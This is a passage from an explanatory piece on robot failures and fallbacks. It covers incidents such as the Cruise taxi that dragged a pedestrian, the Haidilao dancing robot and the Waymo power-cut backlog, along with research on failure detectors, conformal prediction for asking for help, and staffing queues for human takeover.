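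Calls from the button went to Knightscope, the company that leases out the robot, and not to the police. The local police chief said his department had not yet connected the button and so was not advertising it. But no sign in the park explained this, and people would expect a button on a machine marked "POLICE" to call the police.

The instruction to step aside was probably the robot's standard response to someone blocking its path. Guebara had to stand close to the robot to press the button, so trying again to get help may have kept triggering the instruction. That would be an escalation loop, but she recalled continued ringing and only one instruction to move.

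The robot delayed the call to the police, but the article does not give the length of the delay. About 15 minutes after the 911 call, a woman was taken away on a stretcher with a bleeding cut to her head. She had been injured in the fight, and an earlier call might not have prevented it. It is also unclear whether anybody at Knightscope responded when the button was pressed. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists the woman among the people the robot allegedly harmed (*Incident 77*). NBC News' account supports the claim that the robot delayed the call, but not that it harmed her.

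Without the button, Guebara would probably have phoned for help at once. The café robot's "allergy or feeling ill" button could cause the same delay if its alert went to the manufacturer or to a screen nobody was watching. Before the robot serves anyone, the owner should press the button during a normal shift and time how long the employee takes to arrive.

### A dancing robot at a hot pot restaurant

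A video that spread in March 2026 shows a humanoid robot at a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocking plates and chopsticks off a table as it dances, then continuing to dance. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) cites a local newspaper's report that one employee grabbed the robot from behind while trying to open its control app, two more came to help, and all three had to duck to avoid its arms. The robot carried on for another minute, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*.

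Haidilao said that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and that its movements were preprogrammed, according to a statement quoted in eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026). The company said that the robot had been closer to a table than usual at a guest's request, and that the lack of space had affected its movement. An employee instead said that somebody had pressed "crazy dance" in a tight space, according to The Daily Beast's *Restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos*.

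Both explanations may be true, and neither requires a broken part. The robot was outside its operating conditions, and a dance that is harmless on an open floor becomes dangerous there. It is therefore plausible that the robot was not malfunctioning, as the company claimed, but harder to accept that it was not out of control, since three employees were struggling to stop it.

The robot's first blow to the table would have made a mess even if the robot had stopped there. But it continued its routine, which put staff at risk because they had to restrain it within reach of its swinging arms. The damage was slight. An employee mentioned only a few spilled sauces, and Jacobs reports no injuries in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*. The video cannot show whether the robot's software registered the collision.

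It is also unclear whether the robot had an emergency stop. A technology analyst at NBC News said it must have had one but the employees could not use it. Some viewers of the video asked why there was no red button on its back. Searching a phone app with one hand while holding a moving robot with the other is a poor substitute for a button. Cutting the power immediately might have made the robot fall onto an employee or a pot of hot broth. The robot needed a stop button that every server knew how to find, and that lowered its arms and kept it standing.

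People's Daily's *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026) describes how a robot injured a visitor at a trade fair in Shenzhen in 2016. An exhibitor's employee pressed "forward" instead of "back", and the robot drove into a glass panel, which broke and cut the visitor's ankle. The manufacturer said that the robot's open visor had switched off its obstacle sensors and that the employee had not pressed stop in time.

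### The Cruise taxi that stopped and then pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Exponent reconstructed these events from the taxi's own data:

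| Seconds after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi is travelling at about 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Its traction control reacts because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

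During the second movement, the taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

After a collision, Cruise's software made the taxi either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. This frontal impact should have led to an emergency stop, but the software classified it as a side impact. Just before the collision, the laser sensors that help track nearby objects could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. A mapping error also contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane.

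According to Exponent, the taxi would have responded the same way even if it had identified her as a pedestrian. The software treated anything the taxi hit that was not a vehicle as a possible person, yet it still made the taxi pull over. It had the wrong location for her because the collision detector relied on tracking data that had already become unreliable. This is a common-cause failure, like the wrong order record that causes errors in both the café robot and its check. The wheel sensors did not depend on the tracking data, and they ended the movement. Without them, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres), according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

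Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has no doubt that the taxi's second movement made the woman's injuries much worse. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood along the taxi's path, which supports this. The published reports do not separate those injuries from the ones caused by the first car and the taxi's first impact, so nobody can calculate exactly how much harm the second movement added. Koopman and Exponent also disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her, but that concerns the original failure, not the taxi's response to it.

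Pulling over is a sensible default after a scraped door, but not when a person may be under the car. Koopman suggests that public criticism of Cruise taxis for blocking streets may have encouraged the design. Suppose driving on with a person underneath is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute. By the threshold used earlier for remaking a drink, the taxi should move only if the probability that nobody is there is above 99.9%. An impact with something the software cannot identify does not justify that much confidence. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

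The taxi waited about a twentieth of a second. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to its video and sound within five seconds of the impact, and one of them saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet, but the taxi was already pulling over. Koopman argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that it should have waited for their decision. Even ten seconds might have been enough. Waiting only works if somebody is free to answer, and Waymo, another driverless taxi company, later had a backlog of help requests during a power cut.

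Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and wrote an update that would have kept the taxi stationary in this crash. It estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. The chance of at least one such crash over that distance was about 39% if the true rate was one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it was one per 100 million. One crash isn't enough to establish the rate, but it makes the higher rate more plausible.

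### A delivery robot on a kerb ramp

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman was crossing a busy four-lane street in Pittsburgh in her power wheelchair. A Starship Technologies delivery robot was standing on the kerb ramp at the far side. In an essay on the National Center on Disability and Journalism website, she writes that the robot did not move as the walk signal was ending, and that she was still in the road when the traffic light turned green. She forced her wheelchair up the kerb beside the ramp to reach the pavement, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway.

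Waiting at the roadside protects a delivery robot from traffic, but this robot blocked the ramp and left Ackerman exposed to traffic. By her account, the danger came entirely from the robot standing still, because she could have rolled straight up the ramp if it had been clear. The University of Pittsburgh, where she was a doctoral student, paused its trial of the robots less than two hours after she described the incident online.

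Starship's spokesman apologised and told The Pitt News that the robots were meant to wait behind the ramp and that the company had corrected a mapping error at that junction (*Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns*, 2019). Without the correction, the error would probably have put a robot in the way again on later trips.

Starship then watched the robot's video and issued a new statement without the apology. Its spokesman said that Ackerman had travelled "past the robot without stopping", The Pitt News reported. This conflicts with her description of sitting in the road, but the ramp could still have been blocked, because a wheelchair user could keep moving and still have to climb the kerb. The newspaper reported the company's description of the video, which is not enough to settle the disagreement.

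Other wheelchair users described similar problems. Heather Tomko said that she could not get past a robot in the middle of a pavement earlier the same day. The Spoon cites a local report that a robot had blocked Alisa Grishman earlier that month. Three such reports within weeks, during a trial, suggest that the problem went beyond one badly mapped corner. The university resumed the tests after Starship changed its software, and the service was running by January 2020, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

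Changing the map at a junction does not help when a robot meets somebody elsewhere on the pavement. Girma (2020), a deafblind disability rights lawyer, describes meeting a delivery robot while walking with her guide dog. She hoped it would detect her and roll away, but it stayed still. The dog, which had not been trained for this, sat down. Standing still avoids a collision, but it can leave the robot and the pedestrian each waiting for the other to move. A robot that has been blocking somebody for a few seconds should try the next rungs of its fallback ladder, which are backing out or calling a remote operator.

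### Burns and cuts at first contact

Some robot accidents cause all their harm before any fallback could begin. On 14 November 2026, a robot carrying hot beef-rib soup along a restaurant corridor in Pocheon, South Korea, collided with a young boy who was walking towards it and had looked back for a moment. The soup spilled on his arm and caused second-degree burns, according to The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026). iNews24's *서빙로봇과 '쾅' 부딪친 아이, 화상 입어* (2026) also reports that the hospital told the family to expect a year of follow-up visits.

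Once the soup had spilled, it made little difference whether the robot stopped, apologised or carried on. The boy's guardian argues that the restaurant should have covered the soup or put it on a lower shelf. Either measure would work even if the robot failed to detect a child. Covering the soup is the better option, because a lower shelf shortens the fall but may bring an uncovered bowl closer to a small child's face. The guardian is discussing compensation with the restaurant's insurer and pursuing a criminal complaint.

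Security-camera footage shows the collision but not what the robot's sensors detected. If the robot had already begun to brake, the braking might have helped tip the soup. If it had not detected the boy, it needed better sensors as well as a lid. News reports do not establish which happened.

A similar collision in Chaozhou, China, led to a court judgment. In March 2024, a serving robot knocked down a child under four who was running in a restaurant, and the child was cut above the left eye. The restaurant paid part of the medical costs and waived the bill for the meal. The family sued for more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), arguing that the restaurant had no safety signs and too little protection. The restaurant replied that staff had repeatedly told the mother to watch the child.

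According to People's Daily, the court found that the restaurant had not proved that it met its duty to keep customers safe, and that the child's guardian had been careless. It ordered the restaurant to bear 50% of the loss. This figure divides responsibility between the restaurant and the family and is not an estimate of how much of the injury the robot's design caused. The article reports no finding about the robot's sensors or software. The judge later advised restaurants to put up clear warnings, plan robots' routes sensibly, maintain the machines and train staff.

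These two cases suggest that the café robot's safety budget should not all go to recovery, because a lid on a hot drink protects a customer even during the first failure.

### What incident reports leave out

None of these reports includes a full count of hours without incident. Taco Bell said in 2025 that its software had successfully processed two million orders, but a failure rate can't be calculated without the number of failed orders. The Mountain Dew clip had more than 21.5 million views, over ten for every successful order. Someone who had seen only the clip would probably overestimate how often the software got stuck.

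Videos spread because they are funny or alarming, which has little to do with how much harm a default causes overall. Suppose one robot default adds harm in 10 of 10,000 failures, each time by sending plates across a dining room. Another adds harm in 500 of 10,000 by serving milk that customers cannot see. The first could produce ten popular videos and the second none. Successful repairs are also missing from the videos, since few people would film a robot that asks them to repeat an order and then gets it right.

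Several articles about one incident may also depend on the same few sources, so finding the same explanation in all of them doesn't mean it was independently confirmed. Most of what the press reported about the Haidilao robot comes from a single video, one employee's account and the company's statement.

The company that made or ran the machine usually holds the best evidence. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October 2023. Cruise played or tried to play the full video at those briefings, but poor internet connections probably disrupted playback at three of them, and the presenters did not point out the dragging. The video Cruise showed reporters left out the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but it did not interview them. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients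 were both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both published reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

An injured customer has even less access to a robot's records. Zheng Fei, a law professor quoted by People's Daily, says companies hold the technical data and operating logs, which makes it harder for victims to prove what caused an injury. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes that lets people ask a court to collect evidence they cannot obtain themselves. This helps only if the log still exists and contains the relevant data.

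A café owner can deal with much of this in advance by requiring the supplier to give the café its own copy of the robot's log. The log should count every order, repeated question, remake and call for help, including those that ended well. For each complaint, it should also keep the order record, the carton scan, and the time of every command the robot carried out after the customer complained.

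## Tests of robots that detect unfamiliar situations and ask for help

A robot that recognised trouble as it arose could call for help before serving the drink, whereas a log helps people work out what went wrong afterwards. Researchers have built such alarms mainly for robots that learn their movements from examples. Many of these robots use vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the lid on the pot", and produce a short series of movements.

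A model of this kind produces a movement whatever the camera shows. Zhong and colleagues point out that it learns to imitate demonstrations, doesn't estimate the results of its movements and has no way to abstain. A café arm trained on one shape of carton would still reach for a taller one, perhaps just as smoothly. According to *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), these models succeed at up to 80–90% of the tasks they trained on, but only 30–60% of new ones. Language models that plan a robot's steps can also give a wrong plan with high confidence.

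An alarm could look for three kinds of trouble:

| Question | Café example | One way to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the instruction ambiguous? | "A latte with no milk" | Compare the robot's confidence in each possible drink |
| Is the input unfamiliar? | A new brand of oat milk in a taller carton | Measure how far the camera images are from the training data |
| Is the task failing? | The cup has slipped out of the gripper | Look for patterns that accompanied earlier failures |

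Each of these problems can happen without the others. The arm may grip the taller carton without trouble, and a cup can slip in familiar surroundings. If cow's milk is put where the oat milk should be, it might set off none of these alarms, because the order is clear, the counter looks normal and the arm moves as it should.

### Asking when more than one action is plausible

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, studied how robots that use a language model to plan can handle ambiguity. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The robot should ask which bowl the person means. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's rough confidence scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

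For café orders, it would work like this:

1. The language model lists four possible drinks, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.
3. Before the robot opens to the public, its designers run these steps on past orders for which they know the right answer. Each past order gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer, so a high score means that the model gave the right answer little weight.
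4. The designers choose a cut-off from these scores.
5. For a new order, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus the cut-off. If exactly one option survives, the robot makes that drink. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose the designers have 99 past orders and want the right drink to be kept as an option 90% of the time. They sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and use the 90th as the cut-off. The general rule for finding this position is to add one to the number of past cases, multiply by the target, and round up. Here that gives 0.9 × 100 = 90.

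The extra one stands for the new order. If the new order resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, in which case the right drink remains an option.

If the 90th score is 0.75, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 25%:

| Customer's words | Oat latte | Soy latte | Black coffee | What the robot does |
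|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An oat latte" | 94% | 3% | 1% | Makes an oat latte |
| "A latte with no milk" | 48% | 31% | 15% | Asks, "Oat or soy?" |

The method works even with a poor language model, but the robot asks for help more often. A poor model gives low confidence to many right answers, so the cut-off has to be looser and more options pass it. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, the method still met its target, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with a version of Google's PaLM 2.

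### What the guarantee covers

Ren and colleagues also tested the method on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%:

| | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Conformal prediction | 87% | 76% | 67% |

The plans met the target, but the completed tasks did not, because the guarantee doesn't cover an arm that drops something. It also holds only if the robot has identified the objects correctly and the person gives the right answer.

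A robot that asked for help in two thirds of cases would overburden a café's staff, but Ren and colleagues deliberately included ambiguous requests, and most café orders are clearer. Robots using today's language models would probably also need help less often than those using models from 2023, though the calculation is the same.

The 90% is an average over all orders, so it may not hold for customers with a milk allergy. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 orders mention an allergy. The robot could get all 10 wrong and still reach 90% by getting 900 of the others right. Designers could calibrate allergy orders separately and set a stricter target, but they would need many more examples. For a target of 99%, the cut-off would be the largest of 99 scores, so one odd order would determine it. A target of 99.9% would need at least 999 past allergy orders, which the café would collect only after serving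 about 100,000 customers.

The result also depends on chance, so with a particular set of 99 past orders, the true long-run rate could easily be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and made the cut-off more cautious to allow for this.

The main weakness is the assumption that new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose the café starts selling coconut milk after the designers have calibrated the robot, and nobody updates the robot's menu. A customer orders a coconut latte, and the language model gives 90% confidence to a latte with coconut syrup. Only that option remains, so the robot makes it with cow's milk without asking. The new order does not come from the same mix as the 99 old ones, so the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

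Designers of failure detectors often use conformal prediction to limit false alarms, but the limit can fail to hold on new tasks. Gu and colleagues set their alarm's threshold using familiar tasks and then tested it on new ones. In three of five sets of tests, false alarms exceeded the limit they had chosen.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

A robot can fail in too many ways for designers to collect examples of them all. In one simulated task, a robot that had to put a square on a peg sometimes failed to pick the square up, dropped it too early or too late, or left it tilted. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, therefore trained their detectors only on successful runs. Their most reliable detector learns the normal patterns in the camera images and the robot's positions, and gives a high score to anything unusual. The alarm threshold changes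 during the task, because what is normal at the start may be a bad sign later.

The detectors monitored a two-armed robot in tests where it folded a towel and wiped up a spill. The best detector in each test had an average balanced accuracy of about 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm, so guessing would give 50%. The 74% is a little optimistic because someone installing a detector wouldn't know beforehand which one would do best. Most detectors raised the alarm well before a successful run would normally have ended, but in a café that could still be after the robot had poured the milk.

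Some runs began in conditions the robot had rarely or never met in training. The towel was crumpled and lay beside a blue spatula, or it was green although the training towels for that task were all white or grey. With a threshold set on familiar runs, most detectors did worse on these runs, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure.

Xu and colleagues reply that the robot was often slow or jerky in these successful runs, which perhaps should count as failures. That is a fair point for an engineer who wants to improve the robot, but a café employee who has to come over whenever somebody leaves a green cloth on the counter will still consider these false alarms. Setting a new threshold from successful runs in the new conditions helped, but somebody first has to notice that the conditions have changed.

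The detectors also sometimes relied more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. A detector like that would be little help in spotting a different carton.

### Detecting a task that is going wrong

Gu and colleagues looked for signs of failure inside the vision-language-action model. In simulation, the model's internal activity often looked similar when a task was going wrong, even across different tasks. They trained a small network on successful and failed runs to recognise this pattern.

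Gu and colleagues measured performance as the chance, out of 100, that a detector gives a failed run a higher score than a successful one. Guessing would give 50. On new tasks in simulation, their better version averaged 78. They then tested detectors on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, using 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. On tasks left out of training, no detector exceeded 64. They suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

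*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later detector that combines two alarms and needs no failed runs for training. One alarm detects unfamiliar input by measuring how far the model's internal activity is from its activity on the training data. The other compares successive plans. These models plan further ahead than they act, so a model might plan 20 movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. When a task is going well, the new plan mostly agrees with the unused part of the old one, so repeated disagreement suggests trouble.

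Seligmann and colleagues tested the combined detector on real robots running two models, X-VLA and π0.5:

| Task | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

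The table gives false alarms as a share of successful runs. It leaves out a sixth task, which involved cups, because the published figures for that task are identical for both models and probably contain a copying error.

These percentages are rough. Each threshold came from only 20 successful runs, with a false-alarm limit of 5%. The rule used for the café orders then sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, so one unusual run can make an alarm much less sensitive. Some tasks also had very few successful runs to test. The published accuracy figures imply that X-VLA succeeded in only about one test run of Stack T, so its 0% false-alarm rate there is almost meaningless.

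With π0.5, the detector missed two thirds of the failures in Mixer, a task that depends on following a spoken or written instruction. Seligmann and colleagues warn that the detector can miss a robot that stops confidently or ignores its instructions. A café arm that ignored the word "oat" and smoothly poured cow's milk would be an example. Seligmann and colleagues also write that nobody should rely on the detector alone for safety around people.

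The alarm based on disagreement between plans is slower, because it triggers only after the disagreement persists. The unfamiliarity alarm tends to react sooner but is less accurate. Seligmann and colleagues combine timing and accuracy in a single score that can't be converted into seconds, so a café owner couldn't use it to tell whether the arm would stop before pouring.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, deal with timing more directly. For each failed run, they marked when the robot made an obvious mistake or got so stuck that it needed help. They trained their detector on the period before that moment and credited it only for alarms that came in time. *FailureSpot* (2026) similarly dates a failure from the moment the robot stops making meaningful progress.

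They also set the threshold to limit both false alarms and missed warnings, whereas earlier detectors limited only false alarms. In their main tests, both limits held every time the method could certify a threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40–86% of those cases, though this was far more than the 0–21% for earlier detectors.

### Robots that repeat a failed step

A limit on retries works only if the robot detects that an attempt has failed. Gu and colleagues saw simulated robots miss an object and then make the placing movement with an empty gripper, much like the coffee robot that brewed without a capsule. Other robots froze or shook in one position. Some may keep grasping at an object and missing until time runs out.

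Newer models still have this problem. Seligmann and colleagues also describe robots that retried an action in an endless loop or fell back on movements that did not suit the situation. Neither team counted these loops in a way that shows whether newer models repeat themselves less often.

The robot probably repeats a missed grasp for the same reason that the arm held still in the simulated battery test. The camera images look almost the same after the miss as before it, so the model produces almost the same movement.

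An alarm that looks for disagreement between plans may miss such loops, because a robot repeating a mistake may plan consistently. The unfamiliarity alarm tended to do better on these tasks. A simple counter could also help. If the café arm's gripper has closed on nothing twice, the program should stop the arm, whatever the learned model outputs next.

People also find it hard to say when a series of retries becomes a failure, because a robot that has missed several times may still succeed at the next attempt. Gu and colleagues had this difficulty when they labelled their videos, so their labels, and any measurement of delay based on them, depend partly on judgement.

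A robot needs some information about why its last attempt failed to change its method sensibly. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector sorts failures into ten types, such as a bad grasp, a bad placement or no progress. Their system uses the failure type to adjust the robot's later movements, and they report higher success rates in tests on real robots.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) examines the causes of failures more closely. Its program, MIND, breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of signals and labels those that reliably match a fact, such as "the gripper is near the bowl". If the gripper closes just short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the model located the bowl incorrectly or triggered the grip too early. When the signal for closing is active but the signal for being near the bowl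 is not, MIND reports that the gripper closed too early.

Ahmed and colleagues checked some of these names by forcing a signal on while the robot moved. For 12 of 14 types of movement, the robot then moved in the named way in 92–100% of steps, up from 0–25%. This is good evidence that the signals influence the robot's behaviour rather than just accompany it. However, MIND does not correct the failure.

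### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose a café chain's robots take 1,000 orders a day, of which 10 involve something unfamiliar. If the detector catches 90% of the unfamiliar orders and raises a false alarm on 5% of the ordinary ones, it will produce about 50 false alarms a day and 9 correct ones.

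It catches 9 of the 10 unfamiliar orders, and one passes unnoticed. It also raises about 49 false alarms, because 5% of 990 is 49.5. Staff therefore get about 58 calls a day, of which 9 are genuine, or roughly 15%. In general,

share of calls that are genuine = d × u / (d × u + f × (1 − u))

where u is the share of orders that are unfamiliar, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. The next table shows what happens if the detector improves:

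| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Calls a day | Share genuine | Unfamiliar orders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 58 | 15% | 1 |
| 99% | 5% | 59 | 17% | 0.1 |
| 90% | 1% | 19 | 48% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 90% | 1 |

Improving detection prevents more dangerous drinks but barely changes the number of calls for help. Reducing false alarms cuts the number of calls but does little to prevent dangerous drinks. An owner choosing between two detectors needs the detection rate and false-alarm rate of each, along with an estimate of how often unfamiliar orders occur.

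Laboratory results can hide this problem because the robots fail so often. In Seligmann and colleagues' Mixer task with X-VLA, the detector flagged 17% of successful runs, yet 98% of its alarms were genuine because about 89% of the test runs failed. In a café where 10 of 1,000 orders a day went wrong, a detector with the same error rates would raise almost 180 alarms a day, and only about 5% of them would be genuine.

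A detector can be worth keeping on even if it raises false alarms. With 58 calls for 9 genuine cases, staff make about 6.5 visits for each problem they find. The visits are worthwhile if missing a problem is more than 6.5 times as bad as an interruption and somebody is free to come. Missing a possible allergen is easily that bad, but missing a slightly underfilled cup is not.

The robot could also make a second check, such as scanning the carton again, before it calls anyone. Suppose this check dismisses 80% of the false alarms but also one genuine alarm in ten. Calls fall from 58 to 18, and the genuine share rises to 45%. But the number of unfamiliar orders missed nearly doubles, from 1 to 1.9 a day, so the robot should skip the second check and call at once if the order mentions an allergy. The second check also has to use different information, because running the same detector on another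 photograph would probably repeat the same mistake.

The calculation treats each order separately, but alarms often share a cause. A new brand of oat milk could make every oat latte unfamiliar until somebody updates the robot, and a green cloth on the counter could set off an alarm for every order until somebody moves it. The employee's screen should therefore group alarms that started at the same time and show the camera image. One visit to remove a cloth can prevent dozens of calls, but if the cause is a new carton, the employee should read the ingredients before telling the robot to treat it as normal.

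## Whether staff can take over in time

Grouping alarms saves the employee some visits, but a correct alarm is useful only if she can act on it in time. A handoff needs a person who is free, notice in time, the facts of the case, authority to act, and a safe state that the robot can hold until she arrives. The café robot could lack any of these:

| What is missing | What happens at the counter |
|---|---|
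| A free person | The employee is carrying hot food to the far end of the room |
| Notice in time | The robot calls after serving the latte, and the customer has already sipped it |
| The facts | The screen shows only "Error", so the employee refills the cups and restarts the arm |
| Authority | The employee suspects the carton, but only the supplier can lock the oat drinks |
| A safe state | The arm holds a hot cup over the counter until its motors overheat |

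The longer an employee takes to respond, the earlier the robot has to call for help and the longer it has to remain safe while it waits. If the robot calls before it pours a drink, the employee doesn't have to come immediately, but once it has served the drink, somebody has to reach the customer within seconds.

*Expect the Unexpected* adds that a business has to arrange the people, communication links and permissions beforehand. In one example, a shopping centre's security guard stores a broken robot until a technician arrives, which works only if the robot is easy to move. The café owner should likewise decide in advance who may issue refunds and lock products.

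### One attendant for ten robots

In a hypothetical food hall, ten drinks robots share one attendant. Each robot needs help 1.2 times an hour, and each call takes 4 minutes on average. The 12 calls take 48 minutes an hour, so the attendant is busy 80% of the time. Calls don't arrive at even intervals, so a robot may still have to wait while the attendant helps another.

The simplest queueing model assumes that calls arrive at random and that their lengths vary randomly, with many short calls and a few long ones. If ρ is the share of time the attendant is busy, then

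average wait = average length of a call × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here that gives 4 × 0.8 / 0.2, or 16 minutes before help even starts. The wait rises steeply as the owner adds robots:

| Robots | Attendant busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 3 minutes |
| 8 | 64% | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 11 | 88% | 29 minutes |
| 12 | 96% | 96 minutes |
| 13 | More work than time | Keeps growing |

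Each robot needs 4.8 minutes of help an hour, so an owner who simply divided 60 by 4.8 would conclude that one attendant can look after 12 robots.

A second attendant would cut the average wait for ten robots from 16 minutes to about 46 seconds. Each attendant would then be busy only 40% of the time, which an owner might mistake for waste. Answering calls about possible allergies first would be cheaper. If such calls are rare, each one waits only for the attendant to finish the current job, about 3 minutes on average. That is still too long for somebody struggling to breathe, so the attendant should drop the current job, and the robot's screen should tell people nearby to call an ambulance.

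In the simple model, calls keep coming however many robots are waiting. If a robot stops work completely when it calls, it cannot call again until somebody has helped it. The average wait then falls to about 5 minutes, but an average of 1.5 of the ten robots are out of service. The model fits better if a robot locks only its oat drinks and keeps selling black coffee, because it can call again about another order.

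Both versions treat the robots' problems as unrelated. If a supplier changes the barcode on its oat milk, all ten robots may reject the new cartons on the same morning. If this doubles the calls to 24 an hour, the queue grows by 9 an hour, because the attendant can handle only 15. If somebody corrects the barcode list after an hour, calls fall back to 12 an hour, but the backlog then shrinks by only 3 an hour and takes about three hours to clear. Handoff therefore fails when many robots need it at once, unless the owner has kept staff in reserve. Two attendants could handle 30 calls an hour, and the average wait would settle at about 7 minutes.

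### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment.

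The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation came in a concentrated spike. Answers slowed down, and some cars stayed at junctions while they waited, adding to the congestion. The company gave a fuller account to California's utilities regulator in Waymo (2026), and the city's transport agency replied in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

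| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights go dark, and the cars cope without notable problems |
| 2.20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
| 5.28 pm | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance |
| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
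| 6–8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The car at the substation was in the way hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably doesn't explain that case.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers, so it doesn't measure the backlog alone. In its summary of a city hearing, the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, put the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, but it appears to have confused stops with cars. According to the same summary, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

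The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, and SFMTA believes they spent most of that time on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. The power cut had caused both the cars and the city to need more help at the same time. *Expect the Unexpected* described a similar problem in 2021, in which so many worried customers call a robot company that the person who knows how the accident began cannot get through.

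Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because a car that waits for an answer is following its design. The company suspended the service almost an hour after requests surged. In the food hall, 55 minutes of doubled calls would add about eight to the queue. The waiting cars may also have created an escalation loop, since they added to congestion and congestion can cause more stops, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

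### What Waymo and California changed

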